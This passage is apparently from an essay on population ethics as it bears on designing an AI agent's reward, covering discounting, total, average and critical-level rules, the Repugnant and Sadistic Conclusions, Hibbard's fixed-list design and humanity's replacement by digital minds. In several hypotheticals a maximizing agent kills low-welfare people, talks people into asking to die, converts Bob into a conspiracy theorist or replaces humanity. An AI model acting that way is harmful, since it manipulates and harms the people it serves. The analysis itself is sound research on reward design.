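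If the agent starts a separate clock at each person's birth, patient people can't come to dominate its decisions about the distant future. At age 60, someone with Ben's discount factor has 3.4 times the weight of someone born the same year with Ana's. With a single clock, the ratio would reach about 700 million after a thousand years. But even a ratio of 3.4 is hard to accept if it means the agent does less to relieve Ana's pain at 60 than Ben's. Ada's lower weight seemed fair because she had already spent her inheritance, but if Ana got nothing extra when she was young, a lower weight just punishes her for being impatient.

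One solution is to let people's impatience affect only how they use their own share. Millner and Heal point out that a consistent planner can divide the inheritance once and then let each twin spend her half as she pleases. An agent could likewise give Ana resources to use as early as she likes, while still counting her pain at age 60 as fully as Ben's.

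## Ranking populations of different sizes

Average welfare is total welfare divided by the number of people. If an agent's actions don't affect how many people will exist, the plan with the highest total also has the highest average, so designers don't have to choose between the two. Hibbard's reward, for example, divides by the number of people on a fixed list, so the agent would make the same choices without the division. But when different plans lead to different numbers of people, one plan can have the higher total and another the higher average.

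Suppose an agent can bring about either a small world of 10 billion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 80, or a large world of a trillion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 1. The large world has higher total welfare (1,000 billion versus 800 billion) but lower average welfare (1 versus 80).

### Five population rules

In this table, n is the number of people and a is their average welfare. Apart from the averages, scores are in billions.

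| Rule | Score | Small world | Large world | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | n × a | 800 | 1,000 | Large |
| Average | a | 80 | 1 | Small |
| Critical level, c = 5 | n × (a − c) | 750 | −4,000 | Small |
| Critical range, 0 to 5 | n × (a − c), for every c in the range | 750 to 800 | −4,000 to 1,000 | Neither |
| Variable value, K = 10 billion | a × nK/(n + K) | 400 | 9.9 | Small |

A critical-level rule subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's welfare, then adds up the results. If c is 5, adding a person with welfare 1 lowers the score by 4, even though that life is good for the person living it. The total rule is the case where c is zero. Here, the small world ranks higher for any c above about 0.2.

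Under a critical-range rule, one world is better than another only if it scores higher at every c in the range. The large world scores higher at c = 0 and the small one at c = 5, so neither is better. They aren't equally good either, because slightly improving one wouldn't make it better than the other.

Variable-value rules, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, give each additional person less weight as the population grows. They score a population as a × g(n), where g rises ever more slowly towards an upper limit (K in the table). The rule works like the total rule when n is far below K, because g(n) is then close to n, and like the average rule when n is far above K, because g(n) then hardly changes. With the formula in the table, a new life raises the score only if its welfare is above na/(n + K). This threshold is 40 in the small world, but it would be about 79 in a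 world of a trillion people at welfare 80. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), such a view implies that Noah had a much stronger obligation to have children after the Flood than we have today.

### What an agent would build under each rule

A powerful agent would have many more than two options. Suppose it has 1,000 units of resources to create a population. A life at welfare w requires a fixed amount plus w²/100 units, so each further gain in welfare requires more resources than the last. The table gives the best population under each rule for two values of the fixed amount, with K now at 10.

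| Rule | Fixed cost of 4 per life | Fixed cost of 0.04 per life |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 125 people at 20 | 12,500 people at 2 |
| Critical level, c = 5 | 95 people at 25.5 | 894 people at 10.4 |
| Critical range, 0 to 5 | Any number from 95 to 125 | Any number from 894 to 12,500 |
| Variable value | 9 people at 103 | 10 people at 100 |
| Average | 1 person at 316 | 1 person at 316 |

Under the total rule, the agent tries to produce as much welfare as it can from its resources. It makes each life good when lives take a lot of resources to sustain, and spreads its resources thinly over many lives when they take few. Digital minds could lead to either result, because they might reduce the resources needed to sustain a life or the resources needed to produce high welfare.

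With a critical level of 5, the agent creates no one whose welfare would be below 5. Given the resource requirements assumed here, everyone it creates has welfare of at least 10, however few resources it takes to create a life. Under the average rule, the agent puts all its resources into one person. If other people already existed, it would create someone new only if that raised average welfare.

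### The Repugnant Conclusion

In 1984 Parfit described an implication of the total rule that he found unacceptable and called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". For example, a population whose welfare totals 800 billion ranks below any population of more than 800 billion people at welfare 1, or more than 80 trillion at 0.01. Sidgwick came close to this point a century earlier, writing that utilitarians should want the population to grow beyond the size that gives the highest average happiness.

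Giving up the total rule may not avoid the conclusion, because Parfit also reached it from premises that many opponents of the rule accept. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) gives a tighter version of the argument. Applying it to the two worlds above requires a third, mixed world, in which the 10 billion people of the small world have a welfare of 81 instead of 80 and another 990 billion people exist at 0.1.

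1. The mixed world is better than the small world. All of the original people gain, and the added people have lives worth living.
2. The large world is better than the mixed world. The same trillion people exist in both, but in the large world they are all equally well off and their average welfare is 1 instead of 0.91.
3. If the large world is better than the mixed world, and the mixed world is better than the small world, then the large world is better than the small world.

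Parfit's own argument starts with "mere addition", which adds people with worthwhile lives and leaves the original people exactly as they were. His premise is only that this doesn't make a world worse. He then moves to lower welfare levels in many small steps, each time adding people who are somewhat worse off and evening out welfare. Someone can resist the argument by accepting that the enlarged world is not worse than the original but denying that it is at least as good. Huemer rules out this reply by making the original people better off.

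The average and critical-level rules conflict with the first premise. In the mixed world, the average falls from 80 to 0.91, and the score with a critical level of 5 falls from 750 billion to −4,091 billion. Huemer replies that everyone who would exist in either world has a selfish reason to prefer the mixed one. The original people gain a unit of welfare, and the others would rather have a life slightly worth living than none. Even if we ignore the welfare of people who exist in only one of the worlds, which some philosophers doubt we should count, the mixed world is still better because the original people gain.

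Parfit later tried rejecting the second premise. In his view, a change that destroys one of the best things in life is for the worse, even if it brings people a great net benefit. In the steps toward the large world, people might lose Mozart's music, then Haydn's, until only "muzak and potatoes" remain. Huemer objects that Mozart is only slightly better than Haydn, so it is hard to see why no amount of Haydn could make up for losing Mozart. An agent following this rule might also put a few people's chance to hear Mozart ahead of food and medicine for millions.

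The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject the third premise and accept that one population can be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. An agent that maximises a number can't rank populations this way, because numerical scores can't form such a cycle. Its designers have to reject one of the first two premises or accept the conclusion.

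### The case for accepting it

Huemer accepts the conclusion and argues that our revulsion is unreliable. When we compare the two worlds, we tend to ask which one we would rather live in, which ignores how many people get to live. We can't picture the difference between a billion lives and a trillion. We are also bad at compounding small amounts. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but hardly anyone guesses close to that. Finally, we can easily mistake a slightly good life for a slightly bad one. These are good reasons to distrust a snap judgement about a trillion lives, but they don't show that the judgement is false.

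In the 2021 joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues, mostly philosophers and economists, agree that a population rule can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They don't endorse the conclusion or the total rule, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. They also disagree about the reasons. Some think the arguments for the conclusion are strong. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the conclusion to be well defined. Another reason is that such enormous populations may never be possible, so rival rules might rank outcomes the same way in practice. This last reason is weaker for a superintelligent agent, which might be able to create such populations. The statement also notes that late in life Parfit called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because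 we can't reject strong arguments merely by saying that their conclusions are implausible.

There is also a more positive case for adding. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, imagine a planner who ranks future populations by how many people are in each possible position in life. They place three conditions on the ranking:

- It covers every pair of populations and contains no cycles.
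- Adding the same group of people to both populations never changes their order.
- No difference between two populations is so important that enough repetitions of a smaller difference can't outweigh it.

Rusonik and Gilboa prove that a ranking meets these conditions if and only if the planner can assign a number to each position and rank populations by the sum of everyone's numbers. The second condition extends separability, which prioritarian rules also have, to populations of different sizes. Both the total rule and critical-level rules meet the conditions, because a position gets the number zero if the planner thinks that one more person in that position makes no difference. The third condition is demanding, because it implies that raising enough people's monthly income from $1,000 to $1,100 outweighs a death. Rusonik and Gilboa think many people would find adding the numbers reasonable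 in some settings and not in others, and they don't necessarily see their theorem as an argument for utilitarianism.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

Harsanyi's thought experiment, in which you have an equal chance of being anyone, supports the average rule and favours the small world. But it assumes that you will exist either way. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö proposes taking the risk of not existing into account. If you are one of a trillion possible people, you have a 1% chance of existing in the small world, which gives you an expected welfare of 0.8. In the large world you are certain to exist, with a welfare of 1. You would therefore choose the large world, as the total rule does.

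The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius identified a more serious problem, which he named the Sadistic Conclusion. A rule implies it if the rule sometimes ranks adding people with bad lives above adding people with good lives. Suppose an agent starts with the small world and has to add one of two groups.

| Group added | New total | New average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people at −50 | 795 billion | 78.7 |
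| A billion people at 60 | 860 billion | 78.2 |

An agent that maximises the average creates the 100 million people whose lives are worse than nothing, because they are too few to lower the average much. The average rule also ranks a million people in torment above a single person whose torment is very slightly worse.

Critical-level rules are easier to defend. They avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and still let the agent ignore people it doesn't affect. Zuber and colleagues point out that someone might favour such a rule for practical reasons unrelated to the Repugnant Conclusion, such as doubting that adding people with barely good lives improves the world. But these rules also imply the Sadistic Conclusion. With the critical level c at 5, adding 2 billion people at welfare 1 lowers the score by 8 billion, while adding 100 million people at −50 lowers it by only 5.5 billion. The agent would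 also prefer a world of 10 billion people at −80, which scores −850 billion, to the large world, which scores −4,000 billion even though everyone in it has a life worth living. Huemer finds this far harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion, and he is probably right.

Changing the critical level doesn't solve the problem. A lower level brings the rule closer to the Repugnant Conclusion. At c = 5, slightly more than 7.5 trillion people at 5.1 already outrank the small world. A higher level makes that kind of result more acceptable but counts more good lives as bad for the world.

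Variable-value rules reflect the view that the difference between a thousand people and a million matters much more than the difference between one trillion and two. But in large populations they work like the average rule, so they share its problem. In a world of a trillion people at welfare level 80, the variable-value rule in the first table ranks adding 100 million people at −50 above adding a billion at 60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further difficulty for versions that limit the value of good lives but not the badness of bad ones. If one life in a million is bad, a small population may be good overall, but a large enough population with the same proportions is bad.

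### Counting everyone the agent can't affect

The average and variable-value rules also make an agent's choices depend on people it can't affect. Parfit objected that research on ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether we should have children. Under the average rule it is relevant, because the happier the Egyptians were, the happier a child has to be to raise the average. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show what happens when there are a great many people the agent can't affect.

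Suppose N people exist whatever the agent does, with average welfare c. If the agent adds n people with average welfare a, the overall average changes by

n(a − c)/(n + N)

When N is enormous, n + N is almost the same for every option, so only n(a − c) matters, which is the critical-level score with the background population's average as the critical level. Suppose 4 trillion people already exist at an average of zero. Adding the small world's 10 billion people at 80 raises the average to 0.1995, and adding the large world's trillion people at 1 raises it to 0.2. The average rule now favours the large world, as the total rule does.

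Tarsney and Thomas prove that, with a large enough background population, variable-value rules also behave like critical-level rules. Several rules that subtract a penalty for inequality then behave like prioritarian ones. At least one does not: a rule that gives each person's welfare a fixed fraction of the weight of the next worse-off person's becomes extremely protective of the worst off. It can imply that adding one excellent life, just below the best in the background population, does harm that no number of even better lives could outweigh.

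To gauge the size of the real background population, Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 100 billion wild mammals were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that at least a tenth of them died each year. That makes about 660 million billion mammals. If each counts only in proportion to its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the figure drops to roughly 10 trillion, which is still enough to reverse the ranking in the example if their average welfare is zero. Counting only the 100 billion or so humans who have ever lived would not be enough.

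Most wild animals die young, so Tarsney and Thomas think their average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If it is −1, an agent that maximises the average has a reason to create people whose welfare is −0.5. If the background population instead consists mainly of happy alien civilisations, the agent treats adding many good lives as harmful. A critical-level rule with a fixed c implies only one of the two troubling conclusions, but the average rule can imply something similar to either, depending on who else exists.

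Designers could tell the agent to average welfare only over people in its future. Tarsney and Thomas give an example with two agents that also works for one agent making two decisions. The agent must first create either a person with welfare 0, who will be dead by the second decision, or a person at −1, who will still be alive. It must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If it starts with the person at 0, it will later exclude that person from the average and create the one person at 6, which gives an average of 3 as calculated at the start. If it starts with the person at −1, it will later create the three people at 5 to offset that person's low welfare, which gives an average of 3.5. It therefore creates the person at −1, even though the person at 0 followed by three people at 5 would have averaged 3.75. An agent that could bind itself to a plan might avoid this.

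The background also affects how much an agent should sacrifice to prevent extinction. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people alive now at welfare 1, a 50% risk of extinction, and 100 million billion future people at welfare 2 if humanity survives. The table shows how much of each present person's welfare an agent that maximises average welfare would give up to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

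| Background population, at average welfare 0 | Acceptable loss per present person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 |
| 10 trillion | 0.000004 |
| 100 billion billion | 0.02 |

The last figure is the same as under the total rule, so the average rule doesn't reliably stop an agent from sacrificing present people for a vast future population. People find the average rule attractive partly because they expect it to prevent such sacrifices.

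Maximising average welfare also leaves the agent open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy maximises the average, while the inhabitants of Andromeda maximise the total. The Andromedans could create vast numbers of creatures with bland lives, each with welfare of about zero, and send us proof. We would then have to act almost exactly as the total rule requires. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty objection, since nearly every agent is open to some form of exploitation.

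### Rules that avoid both conclusions

A critical range from 0 to 5 avoids both conclusions. The large world isn't better than the small one, because it scores lower at c = 5. A population of bad lives is never better than a population of good ones, because it scores lower at c = 0. But many worlds can't be ranked against each other. For example, ten billion people at −80 are not worse than the large world, since they score higher at c = 5.

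An agent must act even when it can't rank its options. If it may choose any option that isn't worse than another, it could lower all 10 billion people in the small world from 80 to 70 and add a trillion people at 1. This raises the score from 800 billion to 1,700 billion at c = 0 but lowers it from 750 billion to −3,350 billion at c = 5. Because the two values of c rank the worlds differently, the result isn't worse than the small world. The agent can therefore be allowed to make everyone else worse off if it also adds people whom the rule treats as neither an improvement nor a loss.

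Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, gives a rule that ranks every pair of populations and still avoids both. The score has two parts:

f(Σ g(u_i)) + M

Here u_i is the welfare of person i, and g is either a straight line or a curve like the prioritarian one. The function f always rises but never exceeds some limit. M is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare if everyone's is positive, and zero otherwise. If the limit on f is 1, the small world scores about 1 + 80 = 81 and the large world about 1 + 1 = 2. Adding more people at welfare 1 can't close this gap, because f is already close to its limit. Adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good ones, because it lowers the first term and sets M to zero.

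If one person at welfare 0 joins the small world, M drops from 80 to 0 and the score falls from 81 to about 1, below the large world's 2. Sakamoto considers the rule unacceptable because a single such person could ruin a "galactic utopia" of trillions.

The rule would also rarely change the ranking in practice. If each population contains someone with welfare at or below zero, M is zero for both and only the sum matters, so the ranking is the same as under a total or prioritarian rule. If the agent counts everyone who has ever lived, one child who lived a short life of pain makes M zero in every population it compares, and the Repugnant Conclusion returns.

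Sakamoto's other rule violates continuity, the condition that tiny changes in welfare shouldn't overturn a clear ranking. It ranks populations first by how much negative welfare they contain, and uses good lives only to break ties. Under this rule, no gain to people with good lives could make up for adding one life at −0.001. Sakamoto also proves that no rule meeting a few standard conditions, including continuity, can avoid somewhat broader versions of both conclusions.

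## Whose welfare counts: a fixed list, births and deaths

Population rules compare whole worlds, but an agent receives its reward step by step, so the reward must specify whose welfare counts at each step. If the reward is the average welfare of everyone alive at the time, the agent has a reason to kill people whose welfare is below average and to fill the world with people who are easy to please. Suppose Ana's welfare is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1, so the average is 0.5. Killing Ben raises it to 0.9. If Ben stays alive, adding a third person with welfare 1 raises it to 0.67.

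Adding welfare instead of averaging it protects Ben while his welfare is above zero, because his death would lower the total from 1 to 0.9. But it also gives the agent a reason to create anyone whose welfare would be positive. And if Ben's future welfare is below zero, the agent gains by ending his life, whether or not he wants to live.

### Early deaths and yearly averages

Philosophers have long used cases like Ben's to argue against the average rule. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, replies that we should average people's lifetime welfare. Ben then stays in the average after he dies, and killing him usually lowers that average by reducing his lifetime welfare.

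This reply is harder to use for an agent that gets a reward at every step. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes average welfare at each moment among the objectives that a transformative AI might maximise. Grill shows that yearly averages can reward early death even when they use lifetime welfare. Suppose one person lives 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 90. Another can live 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 50, or die at 70 with 48. If each year's reward is the average lifetime welfare of the people alive that year, the rewards add up to 80 × 70 = 5,600 when both live to 80, and to 70 × 69 + 10 × 90 = 5,730 when the second person dies at 70.

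Grill's solution is to count each life only once, in the year it begins. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023) objects that adding up the average welfare of the lives that begin each year can rank an outcome higher even though everyone in it is worse off. Suppose two lives with welfare 100 and 40 begin in the first year, and one with welfare 20 begins in the second. The averages are 70 and 20, which add up to 90. If the agent freezes an embryo so that the person at 40 is born a year later, and also makes everyone worse off by 1, the averages become 99 and 29, which add up to 128.

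### A rating of zero for the dead

Hibbard's design still averages people's ratings, but it uses a fixed list of people and gives the dead a rating of 0. The table shows how Ben's death changes the average and minimum of his and Ana's ratings, depending on how the agent counts him afterwards.

| Ben | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Dead and dropped from the count | 0.9 | 0.9 |
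| Dead and counted at 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Dead and counted at his last rating | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Dead and counted at 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The agent gains by killing Ben if, after his death, it drops him from the list or counts him at more than his last rating. Counting him at 0 removes that incentive.

The last column shows why Hibbard couldn't combine this safeguard with maximin. The first death, whatever its cause, fixes the minimum at 0 permanently. Using Ben's last rating would keep the minimum at 0.1 or below. The other two methods let the minimum rise but reward the agent for killing Ben. An average doesn't have this problem, because a dead person's 0 lowers the score of every remaining plan equally.

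Rating death at 0 causes a problem even when the agent maximizes an average. Since ratings can't go below 0, no life can score worse than death. Suppose Ben is dying in pain, rates each further year at 0.01 and asks the agent to let him die. The agent keeps him alive because 0.01 is more than 0. Giving death a higher rating would let the agent respect his wish, but would also give it a reason to kill anyone whose life rates below death. Designers could make an exception for people who ask to die, but a persuasive agent might then talk people into asking.

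Hibbard's published equation may not even provide this protection. It sets a person's rating to 0 if they are dead at the time whose values the agent is using. The corrected design uses present values, and Ben is alive now, so a plan to kill him tomorrow would get whatever rating the model of Ben assigns today to a world without him. Most people would rate that world very low, but someone who was depressed or thought himself a burden might not. Hibbard's explanation suggests that he meant the zero to cover deaths the agent predicts, too.

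### When the list grows old

If nobody extends their lives, almost everyone alive today will be dead in 120 years. If predicted deaths count as 0, the agent's reward from then on is 0 whatever it does. Those years carry 30% of the total weight at a yearly γ of 0.99, and 89% at 0.999. So with a fixed list, the γ close to 1 that Hibbard wants puts most of the weight on years when the agent's actions can't change its reward.

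Suppose ten people on the list are still alive, among ten billion who aren't on it. The agent would use any amount of the world's resources to give those ten another year, unless the ten cared enough about everyone else to rate such a future low. Hibbard's argument that the agent would avoid human extinction also no longer holds, because extinction after the last listed person's death wouldn't reduce the agent's reward.

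If present people instead rate futures in which they are dead, their concern for later generations continues to influence the agent. But the later generations have no ratings of their own. The agent would protect a farmer born in 2150 only as far as people alive today care about him, and they know very little about what his life will be like.

### Updating the list

Hibbard suggests updating the list by letting its current members decide by consensus who counts as human. This would allow new kinds of beings to join. The agent could also remove people after they have died. If its plans ignored future removals, this wouldn't give it a reason to kill anyone, but the reward it plans with today would differ from the one it will have later.

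Suppose Ana and Ben are on the list, and the agent has 12 units of food to divide next year, after a child is added. Under today's list, the best plan is to give Ana and Ben 6 units each. Once the child is on the list, the agent would give all three people 4 units each. It therefore has a reason today to lock the food in a store that only Ana and Ben can open, or to prevent the child from being added to the list. If the agent instead takes future members into account, this conflict disappears, but the agent again has a reason to create people who are easy to please.

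Updating people's values causes the same difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores this at −100 now, but once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further exposure at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's values at that step, it will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. If it uses only his initial values, it leaves him alone, but it would keep him a conspiracy theorist forever if he started as one. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many settings.

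Hibbard proposes an agent that learns from its record how much value its past actions produced, using values that are updated at every step. Because the agent learns the updating procedure itself, it has less reason to resist updates. To stop it from altering people, Hibbard adds a filter that compares how people would rate the same stretch of history using their values from before an action and from after it. In the strictest version, the action scores 0 if the later values ever give a higher rating.

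The filter gives a score of 0 to altering Ana so that an empty room delights her. But it also gives 0 to teaching her to love music, if she then rates the same evenings more highly. If the later ratings include those of newcomers, the filter could also reject actions that lead to the birth of contented people while allowing those that lead to the birth of discontented ones. Suppose Ana and Ben rate a stretch of history at 0.9 and 0.1. An action that adds a newcomer who rates it at 0.8 scores 0, because the average rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the newcomer rates it at 0.2 instead, the average falls to 0.4 and the action passes. The filter would therefore stop the agent from mass-producing contented people, but also from helping a couple to have one contented child.

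### Making people happy or making happy people

A fixed list is a simple version of a *person-affecting* view, on which one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. This fits how most people think about having children. The philosopher Jeff McMahan uses "the asymmetry" for the claim that it is wrong to create a child whose life will be miserable but permissible not to create a happy one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the person-affecting view is appealing partly because it supports the second half of this claim.

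A fixed list captures only the half about happy children. If the agent causes the birth of a child who lives in agony, its reward stays the same unless someone on the list minds. Designers could fix this by counting new people's welfare only when it is below zero, but new people could then lower the score and never raise it. If a billion people would be born with welfare of 80 and one with −1, the agent would prefer that nobody be born.

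Critics also ask why a child's misery should count against creating her if another child's happiness doesn't count in favour. The philosopher Melinda Roberts answers that a loss matters only if the person exists in the world where the loss occurs. The miserable child exists in the world where she suffers, while the happy child who is never born misses out only in a world where she doesn't exist. This makes the asymmetry consistent, but it doesn't help with the billion happy people, since none of them would exist to suffer a loss.

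### The non-identity problem

Parfit's main objection to person-affecting views concerns choices that change who will be born. A draft paper by FSH, a philosopher at Hong Kong University, gives welfare levels for a choice between conserving the environment and exploiting it.

| Plan | Present people | Future group A | Future group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | – | 100 |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 | – |

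The two plans lead to different future people because a policy that changes how everyone lives also changes who has children together and when, and a child conceived even slightly later would come from a different sperm cell. The people in Group A have lives worth living and would never have existed under the other plan, so exploiting the environment is worse for none of them. If an agent counts only a fixed list of present people, and those people care only about their own welfare, it exploits the environment, because that plan scores 110 and the other scores 100. That choice seems clearly wrong. A superintelligent agent would face this problem constantly, because almost anything it did on a large scale would change who is born.

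The philosopher David Boonin accepts that such choices aren't wrong. He thinks they seem wrong only because we confuse them with ordinary cases, where low welfare is a sign that someone has been harmed. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, philosophers who clearly distinguish the two still think that exploiting the environment is wrong. Other philosophers would require us to choose the better-off group whenever both groups are the same size. That gives the right answer in the table if A and B are equally large, but a policy that changes who is born will usually change how many are born too.

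Roberts proposes looking at people's chances before the choice is made. Suppose a particular child has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being born under either plan. Her expected welfare is then twice as high if we conserve, so exploiting the environment is worse for her after all. This suits an agent that maximises expected value. However, if the agent adds up expected welfare for every possible child, counting those who are never born at zero, it is maximising total welfare and has a reason to create more happy people. The proposal also doesn't work for Parfit's example of a fourteen-year-old girl who could wait several years to have a child. The later child would come from a different egg, so the child she would have now has no chance of a better start.

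A designer could also put places on the list instead of named individuals, with one place for each person expected to be alive in 2150, whoever that turns out to be. The philosopher Tim Mulgan similarly suggests that a good moral code might teach us to treat future people as if our choices didn't affect who they will be. A list of places handles the environmental example well, but somebody still has to decide how many places there should be, which requires a population rule.

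### Counting everyone who has ever lived

Armstrong (2019), in *Example population ethics*, proposes a rule that needs neither a fixed list nor a special rating for the dead. It ranks everyone who has ever lived or will live from the lowest lifetime welfare, u₁, to the highest, and adds up

b × u₁ + b² × u₂ + b³ × u₃ + …

Here b is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to time, that makes each person count for slightly less than the next worse-off person.

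In a comment, Rohin Shah considers a world with one person at 1,000 and b at 0.99. The score is 990. Adding a person at 1 moves the first person into second place and lowers the score to 0.99 + 980.1 = 981.09, so the agent doesn't create that person. It would create someone only if their welfare were above 10. If the person at 1 already exists, killing them doesn't restore the score to 990, because they stay in the sum. If an early death reduces their lifetime welfare to 0.5, the score falls further, to about 980.6. The agent gains from a death only if the rest of that person's life would be bad for them.

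This neatly separates killing someone from not creating them, but the results depend heavily on b. If b is 0.99, someone 690 places further up the ranking counts for only a thousandth as much. In a world of billions, the agent would serve almost nobody except the few hundred worst-off people it could affect. Moving b closer to 1 spreads the weight across more people but also makes the rule more like the total rule. Armstrong doesn't endorse the scheme and would prefer a greater asymmetry between life and death.

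The scheme also allows the agent to kill people to replace them. Suppose Ben's lifetime welfare would be 60 if he lived on and 50 if he died now, and his resources could support a new person at 90. With just these two people and b at 0.99, the score is 59.4 if Ben lives and 49.5 + 88.2 = 137.7 if the agent replaces him.

### Replacing humanity

FSH argues that nearly every population rule would favour replacing all of humanity in this way. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with a hundred times the human's welfare. Start with 100 humans at welfare 1 and replace one of them. The total rises from 100 to 1,099, the average from 1 to about 10, and the sum of square roots from 100 to 199. Each further replacement also raises all three, until no humans are left. A critical-level rule also favours replacement unless the critical level is above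 111, but then even the digital minds' lives would count as bad for the world.

One reply is that replacement harms existing people. Hibbard's fixed list captures this, because the agent loses the rating of anyone on the list whom it kills, and the digital minds that replace them aren't on the list. But the agent could also replace humanity gradually, by encouraging people to have fewer children and giving the resources to digital minds. As in the environmental example, this could happen without making anyone who ever lives worse off. On a strict person-affecting view, the replacement would then count as neither an improvement nor a loss.

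Another reply is that people have a right to life, however much welfare their deaths would produce. A penalty in the reward wouldn't be enough to protect this right. If each killing reduced the reward by a million units, about a thousand successive sets of ten digital minds would offset the penalty. The designers would have to rule out plans that involve killing before the agent compares scores. They would also have to say how much risk is acceptable, since almost any large project might kill someone. A right to life protects people who exist, so it doesn't prevent gradual replacement either.

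FSH also mentions that we may have reasons to keep valuable things instead of replacing them with more valuable ones. Parents wouldn't swap their child for a happier one, and someone who loves humanity might feel the same about swapping humanity for happier minds. This argument seems the most promising reply to gradual replacement, because it can apply to humanity as a whole as well as to individuals. But it appeals to something besides welfare. Hibbard's agent could take it into account only through people's ratings of possible futures, and only while those ratings still counted.

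FSH's own solution relies only on welfare. It adds up welfare within each group, applies a curve like the prioritarian one to each total, and adds the results. If digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare from the same resources, humans get about 0.1% of the resources under a square-root curve and half under a logarithmic one. But the result depends on how we divide individuals into groups. With the square root, splitting a group with a total welfare of 1,000 into two equal groups raises its score from 31.6 to 44.7, although nobody is better off. The rule also protects humans only as a group, so an agent could replace every living human with a slightly happier one and count it as an improvement.

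## Impossibility theorems and uncertainty about the right rule

Every rule so far for births, deaths and population size leads to some choice that most people would reject. Finding a rule that avoids this may be impossible, because Gustaf Arrhenius, the philosopher who named the Sadistic Conclusion, has proved that no ranking of populations can meet certain short lists of plausible conditions.

### Four conditions that conflict

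Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives one of the simplest of Arrhenius's theorems. It has four conditions, all of which assume that other things are equal:

1. *Quality.* There is at least one population, with everyone at the same very high welfare, that is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
2. *Inequality aversion.* Take a group at a high welfare level and add people at a low one. If the added group is large enough, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at a given level in between.
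3. *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.
4. *Dominance addition.* Adding people with positive welfare while also raising everyone else's welfare doesn't make a population worse.

The quality condition rules out the Repugnant Conclusion, but Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* shows in three steps that the other three conditions together imply it. Suppose population A below meets the quality condition.

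- A: 10 billion people at 80
- B: 10 billion people at 81 and 800 billion at 1
- C: 810 billion people at 2
- D: 810 billion people at 3

By dominance addition, B isn't worse than A. By inequality aversion, C is at least as good as B, and by egalitarian dominance, D is better than C. So D is better than B. But by quality, A is at least as good as D, so A is better than B, which contradicts the first step.

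The second step assumes that 800 billion extra people are enough. A rule that adds up each person's welfare needs at least 790 billion, and one that adds up its square root needs about 183 billion. If a rule needs more, we can enlarge B, C and D, and the proof works the same way.

Huemer's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion is similar, but it uses the fact that moving to equality raises average welfare. Arrhenius points out in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* that a condition about averages assumes a scale on which we can compare people's gains and losses. The four conditions above use only higher and lower welfare levels, so the conflict remains even if we doubt that welfare can be added up.

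The total rule breaks the quality condition, and the average, critical-level and variable-value rules break dominance addition. Someone could instead reject inequality aversion, by holding that no number of small gains could make up for 10 billion people losing excellent lives. Thomas notes that this is harder to believe if welfare can fall from 81 to 2 in a finite number of tiny steps, each worth about as much as a gram of chocolate. At some step, losing one gram's worth of welfare would have to matter more than any number of larger gains to people who are worse off.

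Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't resolve the conflict between the conditions either. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) replaces quality with a condition that is easier to accept, and argues that the conflict remains. The new condition nearly rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which a population with many terrible lives can be better than A if it also has enough lives barely worth living. The total rule implies this conclusion too. Ten billion people at −80 and 1.7 trillion at 1 have a total of 900 billion, compared with 800 billion for A. Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof, but proved a slightly weaker version of the result.

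### Eckersley's case against objective functions

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley concluded from such theorems that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective function that ranks every pair of outcomes, because any such function must violate a strong ethical intuition. People disagree about which intuition to give up, so Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build the choice into a machine. The argument also applies to more ordinary systems, such as one that allocates doctors' time and so trades off the length, quality and number of people's lives.

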